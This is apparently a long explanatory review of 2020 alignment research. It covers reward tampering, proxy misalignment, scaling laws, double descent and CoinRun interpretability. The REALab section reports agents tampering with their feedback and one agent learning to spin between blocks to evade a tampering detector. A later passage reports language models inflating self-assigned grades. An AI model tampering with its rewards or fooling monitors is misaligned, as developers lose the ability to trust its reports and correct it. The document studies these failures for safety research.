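The corruption term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The second factor, the average of ∇log π(k|s) over the policy, is zero. It equals the sum of ∇π(k|s) over all actions, and since the probabilities always add up to 1, their changes add up to 0. This leaves the update that uncorrupted feedback would have produced. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so the corruption depends on k and the term does not vanish.

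Suppose an agent works or tampers with equal probability. Work deserves a score of 1 and tampering 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. Ordinary training records 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, tampering inflates half the scores by 10 whichever action the query was about, so work averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

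The team tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples. The feedback is stored in the world as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or carry away. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

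| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

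Q-learning estimates the value of each action and then favors the best, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, as in the steps above. The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident, and decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Shah thought the higher rate for decoupled Q-learning might be noise. That seems less likely because the two training runs of each decoupled Q-learning agent differed by under three percentage points, though two runs are very few. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a correction required by the Q-learning proof works less well with neural networks.

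The detector's failure is the most instructive result. The detector, a neural network, penalized the agent for tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was high. It caught all tampering by an ordinary RL agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes, so a developer watching the alarms would have concluded that the penalty was working.

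The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query, which Uesato and colleagues considered too strong an assumption for many real settings, probably including REALab. The proof fails when an action raises only its own score. Suppose tampering in the example above added 10 only to queries about tampering. For an agent that tampers with probability p, tampering would score 10p on average and work would score 1, so training would favour work while p was below 0.1 and tampering once p rose above it. Uesato and colleagues expected that, in general, the method would similarly hold up as long as such actions are rare enough. They also assumed accurate approval. In REALab, approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, and the agents took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score.

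Shah had discussed the ideas with the authors, who thank him in the paper and were his colleagues at DeepMind by the time of #126. He liked that the supervisor only has to see that rewriting the file would not help the user, and does not have to recognize it as tampering. His main reservation was that REALab resets after each episode. An agent that learns from experience discovers tampering by trying it. Without resets, one attempt could permanently rewrite the reward, and it would then be too late to withhold reinforcement. He thought the method might do better with future systems that reason about an action before taking it, since they may never try tampering if they have no incentive to.

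DeepMind developed the short-sighted half of the method further. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), including Shah, presented Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It targets multi-step plans in which an early action looks harmless but makes it possible to cheat later. Under MONA, the reward for an early action depends only on the overseer's judgment of that action, so the later payoff does not reinforce it, even if the overseer can't detect the cheating. MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary RL produced in two-step tasks with language models and in longer grid-world tasks representing sensor tampering.

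The REALab results suggest that short-sightedness alone does not prevent all tampering. Agents trained on approval without decoupling did not seek out the blocks, but they still tampered with them when they came across them on the way to an apple.

Tampering with a score now also happens outside toy worlds. When researchers let two small language models grade their own answers and used the grades as rewards, the models inflated the grades without becoming more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarization. Decoupling the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, but the models remained somewhat overconfident.

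### What an incomplete proxy can cost

Even with feedback that nobody can corrupt, the objective may leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this does unlimited harm. In their model the world has L attributes, and people want more of every one. Raising an attribute above its minimum uses up a limited resource, such as money. The AI maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It then drives all the others to their minimum, because anything spent on them could raise the proxy instead. According to the summary in Alignment Newsletter #131, written by the contributor Flo, this leaves people worse off than having no AI at all under four conditions:

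- The minimum values are low enough for the AI to do real damage.
- The cost of raising an attribute, and the utility gained, do not depend on the levels of the others.
- Raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed positive amount.
- Each attribute has diminishing returns that approach zero as it grows.

For example, suppose the true utility is ln x + ln y, and there are ten units of resource to divide, so x + y = 10. The designer forgot y, so the proxy is ln x.

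| x | y | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The last step raises the proxy by 0.10 but lowers true utility by 4.50, and the loss has no limit as y approaches zero. If something kept y from falling below 1, true utility could not drop below 2.20, which is why the first condition matters. The starting point also matters, because an AI that began at x = 1 and y = 9 would raise true utility from 2.20 to 3.22 before it did any harm, so the proxy would look excellent in early tests.

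One remedy is to make the AI hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Another is to let people regularly change the proxy or switch the AI off. For example, at x = 9 and y = 1, an extra unit of y is worth far more than an extra unit of x, so the person would choose y as the new proxy. True utility then rises until x and y are equal, and falls again if nobody steps in. This second remedy works only if the AI changes the world no more than necessary to achieve a given gain.

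Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. The person names the attributes where extra resources matter most and least, and the AI holds the rest constant. If there were a third attribute z and the starting point were (6, 3, 1), the proxy would cover x and z. The AI would move to (3.5, 3, 3.5), which raises true utility from 2.89 to 3.60, close to the maximum of 3.61. Repeating the procedure converges to that maximum.

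Flo had held an informal version of this model and was glad to see it proved. Flo also noted that the AI must not hinder people from updating the proxy, the problem Uesato and colleagues were trying to solve. Shah valued the paper for stating precisely several points already familiar in the field, including the idea that an AI will strip resources from anything its objective omits.

The Twitter findings are a mild real-world example of this problem. Ranking by engagement left out what users said they wanted, and their satisfaction with political tweets fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is still far from the minimum. The drop was probably limited partly because engagement and value still overlap a good deal, and partly because the algorithm can only choose among posts that people have written, whereas the theorem concerns unlimited optimization.

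A proxy can also fail badly without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a goal is worth M, but reaching it sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a long time. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent in a state that is useful only for reaching the goal. If each round trip takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/100 a step, so the agent scores higher on the proxy by staying in the useful state forever and earning M/20 a step.

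### Helpfulness or well-defined tasks

Both of these theoretical results describe an AI that maximizes a fixed objective, which Shah no longer considered a good default picture of advanced AI. On AXRP in December 2020, he recalled that his first research at CHAI had assumed a superintelligent system would maximize some utility function, so people had to give it the right one. By then he was arguing for helpful systems over systems built for the well-defined tasks Filan raised, such as building a thriving city.

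Shah hoped for general techniques because he thought helpfulness means the same thing in every domain. In Alignment Newsletter #130, he conceded two of Filan's three points. He also agreed that much of the field seemed to be aiming for AI that would optimize a person's whole life, or all of humanity's, and called this weird. In #131, he described the goal of alignment as getting an AI to reliably pursue "a fuzzy but relatively well-specified task" at a level beyond human ability. This is close to Filan's position.

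A well-defined task does not by itself prevent tampering. Collecting apples is about as well-defined as a task can be, yet ordinary RL agents tampered in 78% of episodes. Whoever writes down a task can also forget some of the attributes they want, since something like a thriving city has many.

The evidence is mixed on the point Shah did not concede, whether a good city is easier to judge than an improved life. Twitter users could say which political tweets they did not want, even as the algorithm that chose those tweets kept users on the site longer. That supports Shah's view that people can tell whether a system is serving them, provided someone asks. But ranking tweets by users' answers also showed them less from their political opponents, and it is much harder to judge whether that improved their lives.

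## How networks improve with size and what they learn inside

Cotra's forecast relied on scaling laws for language models. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found the same kind of law for images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. All the models were transformers, networks that read data as a sequence of small pieces called tokens and predict each one from those before it. A token of text is roughly a word, and in the pixel models it was one colour value of one pixel.

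### A constant plus a power law

In each domain, the loss followed

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α,

where C is the training compute and the team fitted L∞, C₀ and α separately for each kind of data. The power-law term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute anyone spends.

For photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, L∞ was 2.21 and α was 0.1, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 21%. According to the formula, increasing compute from one petaflop-day (8.6 × 10^19 FLOP) to a hundred lowers the reducible loss from 0.143 to 0.090, but the total loss only from 2.35 to 2.30.

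Both terms have a meaning in information theory. Even a perfect model of a fair coin, which gives each side a probability of one half, has an average loss of 0.693 per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.916. The 0.693 is the coin's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the tosses are. The extra 0.223 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Henighan and colleagues read L∞ as an estimate of the entropy and the power-law term as an estimate of the divergence. This assumes that an unlimited transformer with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly.

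On this reading, transformers with a billion parameters were nearly perfect models of photographs at 8 × 8 pixels. The fits imply that bringing the reducible loss of a whole image down to 1 would take about 2,000 petaflop-days at 8 × 8 pixels, but 1.7 × 10^10 at 16 × 16 and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32 × 32. The last figure is over 10^46 FLOP, more than 100,000 times Cotra's evolution anchor. But practical tasks don't need a perfect model of photographs.

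The team trained its image models further to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. As the models grew, their classification error kept falling along a power law, well past the size at which their original loss had nearly reached its floor. Networks trained only on classification overfitted and got worse beyond a certain size. The last small reductions in the original loss evidently reflected a good deal of useful information that the models had learned about the pictures.

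For mathematics, a program generated problems in algebra, calculus and other subjects at adjustable difficulty levels. The models trained on levels 3 to 10, and the team tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they also did better on the training problems. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss performed about equally well at every level.

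The models' use of captions improved very slowly with size. A billion-parameter model used about 10% of the information in a caption when it produced an image. That share grew with the logarithm of model size, so reaching 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters. A 32 × 32 picture gave the best models as much information as two or three words of caption.

### Larger models or more data

For a fixed compute budget, developers can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. The best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of compute in every domain, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so ten times the compute called for a model five times as large and only twice the data. Henighan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any added compute to train larger models.

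The advice led to a contradiction. A separate scaling law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of data. For 16 × 16 images, the advice was to use only eleven times the data with ten thousand times the compute. The compute law still predicted that loss would fall quickly, so at some point it would predict a lower loss than the data allowed. At least one of the trends had to break before then.

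The team's tentative explanation was that larger models learn more from each token, which makes the compute law steep for a while. Once a model learns nearly all it can from each token, only more data helps, and the compute curve must bend to follow the data law. From then on, developers should put more of their budget into data.

DeepMind revised the advice in 2022, before anyone had reported such a bend. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute on much less data. They thought the earlier work had gone wrong partly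 because it did not match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. This schedule controls how the training steps shrink. Losses measured partway through a long run were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and so favoured larger models over more data. The old ratio was already wrong at the scales people had tested. Cotra's guess that data should grow as the 0.8 power of model size holds up better, since the OpenAI result implied a power of about 0.4 and the Chinchilla result implies 1.

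Chinchilla's ratio minimises only the compute used in training. Henighan and colleagues had noted that the model should be somewhat smaller if the compute used to run it is also counted. Companies with many users now go much further in that direction. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, over 90 times as many per parameter as Chinchilla. Companies also spend compute on RL after the first stage of training, and on letting models reason at length before they answer. A scaling law for the first stage still predicts that stage's loss, but it is much less useful for predicting what the finished system can do.

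### Smooth progress in reasoning

Bergal, who summarized the paper in Alignment Newsletter #125, was surprised that the best model size grew in the same way for such different data. She thought something more fundamental was going on that she did not understand. She saw the main open question as how loss translates into performance on tasks people care about. She was "very unsure" whether generative models trained on the data available in 2020 and then fine-tuned would be transformative, even with 100,000 times more compute.

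Shah was struck by how well the law fitted mathematics, which intuitively requires reasoning. He took this as a sign that "reasoning" is just a name for a certain level of capability, which models would reach gradually. If the word were reserved for algorithms that provably always give the right answer, people would not be reasoning either. He acknowledged that no model had reached that level of capability yet and that progress might still jump when one did, though he would not have bet on it.

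In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, one of the first reasoning models, which it had trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o, released that May, solved 12%. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily as it increased the compute for RL or the time o1 spent reasoning. That fits Shah's view that there is no threshold at which reasoning begins, even though the gap between the two models looked like a jump. But the gain depended on a new kind of training, so extrapolating the 2020 curves would not have predicted when it came.

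Bergal's doubt is harder to test. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so five more orders of magnitude would be 3 × 10^28. GPT-4.5 took somewhat over 10^26, which is only about halfway there on a logarithmic scale. Leading models have also had extensive RL on tasks with checkable answers, which goes beyond the fine-tuning she had in mind. Transformative AI has not arrived, but METR's estimate that automation is already speeding up AI research suggests her doubt was too strong.

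The same issue covered reinforcement learning, where data was scarce. An anonymous paper, *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, measured how much experience agents needed to reach a fixed score and how fast that amount had fallen over the years.

| Task | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari video games | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated control, with the state given as numbers | 5 to 24 months |
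| Simulated control, from images | 4 to 9 months |

With a doubling time of four months, algorithms need only an eighth as much experience after a year. The gains came mainly from reusing old experience, learning a model of the environment, and adding training goals that help the network learn useful features. Larger networks contributed little. The study covered only published results on three sets of tasks and could not measure how much of the gain came from careful tuning. Bergal was surprised by the speed. She thought robotics still needed better algorithms, because real robots can't collect data on the scale of the internet. But she speculated that AI trained where data is plentiful might eventually find those algorithms faster than people could.

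### Why test error can fall twice

Scaling laws describe how loss falls steadily as models grow. In some experiments, though, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Shah had covered it in #77 and was not convinced that it always happens. The highlight of #129 was *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which offers an explanation of the pattern.

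The explanation divides error into two parts, squared bias and variance. Suppose someone trains the same kind of network many times on different samples of data. For one input whose correct answer is 6, half the networks predict 3 and half predict 5. The average prediction is 4, which is 2 below the correct answer, so the squared bias is 4. Each prediction is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. They add up to 5, the average squared error, (9 + 1)/2.

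Classical theory predicts that larger models have lower bias but higher variance, so error should fall at first and then rise. Yang and colleagues found that bias does fall, but variance rises to a peak and then falls as well. The result depends on the relative size of the two, as these invented numbers show:

| Model size | Squared bias | Low variance | Total | High variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
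| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With low variance, the total falls all the way. With high variance, it falls to 0.40, climbs to 0.55 and falls again.

To measure variance, the team split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, into two halves, trained a network on each half and compared the predictions. They did this for three random splits at each network width, from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. They then subtracted the variance from the test error to get the bias. On clean data, variance was small and the error kept falling as width increased. When the team replaced 10% or 20% of the labels with random ones, variance grew and double descent appeared. This explains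 why earlier researchers often had to add wrong labels to see double descent. The hump in variance also appeared with other datasets, network designs and loss functions.

Why variance should fall again remained unclear. The team proved that it does in a simple linear network with d inputs and p hidden units, whose first layer is random and stays fixed. With γ = p/d between 0 and 1, unlimited data and almost no penalty on large weights, the result is

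squared bias = (1 − γ)², variance = γ(1 − γ), total = 1 − γ.

Variance peaks when there are half as many hidden units as inputs. Shah offered an informal explanation for this. Suppose a network could learn F small facts but has room for only N of them. The number of possible selections is largest when N is half of F, so networks with different random seeds would differ most at that point. If each network picks its facts at random, the variance for each fact is proportional to (N/F)(1 − N/F), which has the same form as the team's formula. Shah disliked relying on the idea of "facts" and hoped someone would find a more mechanistic account.

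The linear case also reveals a gap in the explanation, because with unlimited data the choice of training sample makes no difference and all the variance comes from the random first layer. *Understanding Double Descent Requires A Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, also from 2020, makes the general point that total variance hides how much each source of randomness contributes.

Nicholas, who wrote the summary in Alignment Newsletter #129, inferred that larger models should become more robust, which would make powerful AI safer. His evidence was that most of the extra error on images with added noise, blur or weather effects came from bias, and deeper networks had less bias. The experiments support his conclusion for corrupted photographs, but they have little bearing on an AI that stays competent in a new situation and pursues the wrong goal there.

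Shah wanted to know whether variance could also explain why error sometimes falls twice during a single training run. Later work suggests that the cause is at least partly different. According to *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025), one group found that the effect arises because networks learn features at different scales, and that using different learning rates for different layers reduces it.

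Double descent has since come to look less mysterious and less important in practice. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades and shows it in linear models too. Shah's doubts about how general it is have held up well. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because common training practices suppress it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still explains it mainly through variance, but a complete theory is missing. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) finds that none of the information-theoretic frameworks it reviews has been shown to explain the effect in all cases.

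### Inside an agent that plays CoinRun

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network achieves its performance. None of the twelve issues had interpretability in its title, although Shah had led an earlier issue, #111, with the Circuits hypotheses, the idea that people can understand a network's parts and the connections between them. He also led a later issue, #147, with an overview of the field. In November 2020, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues published *Understanding RL Vision*, a good example of what researchers could do at the time. They studied an RL agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level.

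The agent's network produces a value, its estimate of the chance of reaching the coin, with later success counting for slightly less. The team wanted to know how much each object on the screen raised or lowered that value. They looked at the activations, the numbers that one middle layer produces for a given screen, and divided the value among them:

1. Start with all the activations in the layer at zero and raise them together in small steps to their actual levels.
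2. At each step, measure how sensitive the value is to each activation.
3. Average these sensitivities over all the steps and multiply each by the activation's final level.

The shares add up exactly to the change in value. For example, if the value is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, each gets a share of 3, for a total of 6. Using only the sensitivities at the end would give each a share of 6 and count the change twice.

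The team then grouped activations that tended to matter together and looked at the screens where each group was strongest. The groups matched objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The display also revealed mistakes. For a single frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

The team tested this interpretation by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the group of activations for one object, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

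| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mostly caused the predicted failure. The rise in the last column probably occurred because enemies can turn around. But when the team made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels, so the buzzsaw edit had removed only about two-fifths of the agent's ability to avoid them. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display had missed.

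CoinRun generates its levels at random, and the team suspected that this variety made the features interpretable. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many features were interpretable. The table gives averages over two agents for each number of levels.

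| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judges often disagreed, and they could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

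Even clear features don't show what an agent is trying to do. When other researchers later put the coin in random places, a trained CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only if it happened to run into it. Hilton and colleagues had already noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so a network could raise the value by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with much the same result. The shares show how a network calculates its value on familiar levels, but when two things always appear together, the shares can't show which one the agent would pursue if they were separated.

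Most of the field has since turned to language models. *200 COP in MI*, a later list of open problems, still cites the CoinRun study as a reason to work on RL agents, though its author specialises in language models. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet and repeated the editing test in reverse. When its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. In 2025, they traced the steps a newer Claude model took to reach particular answers, but gained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the tool Anthropic had used in 2024, after simpler methods proved better at detecting harmful requests.
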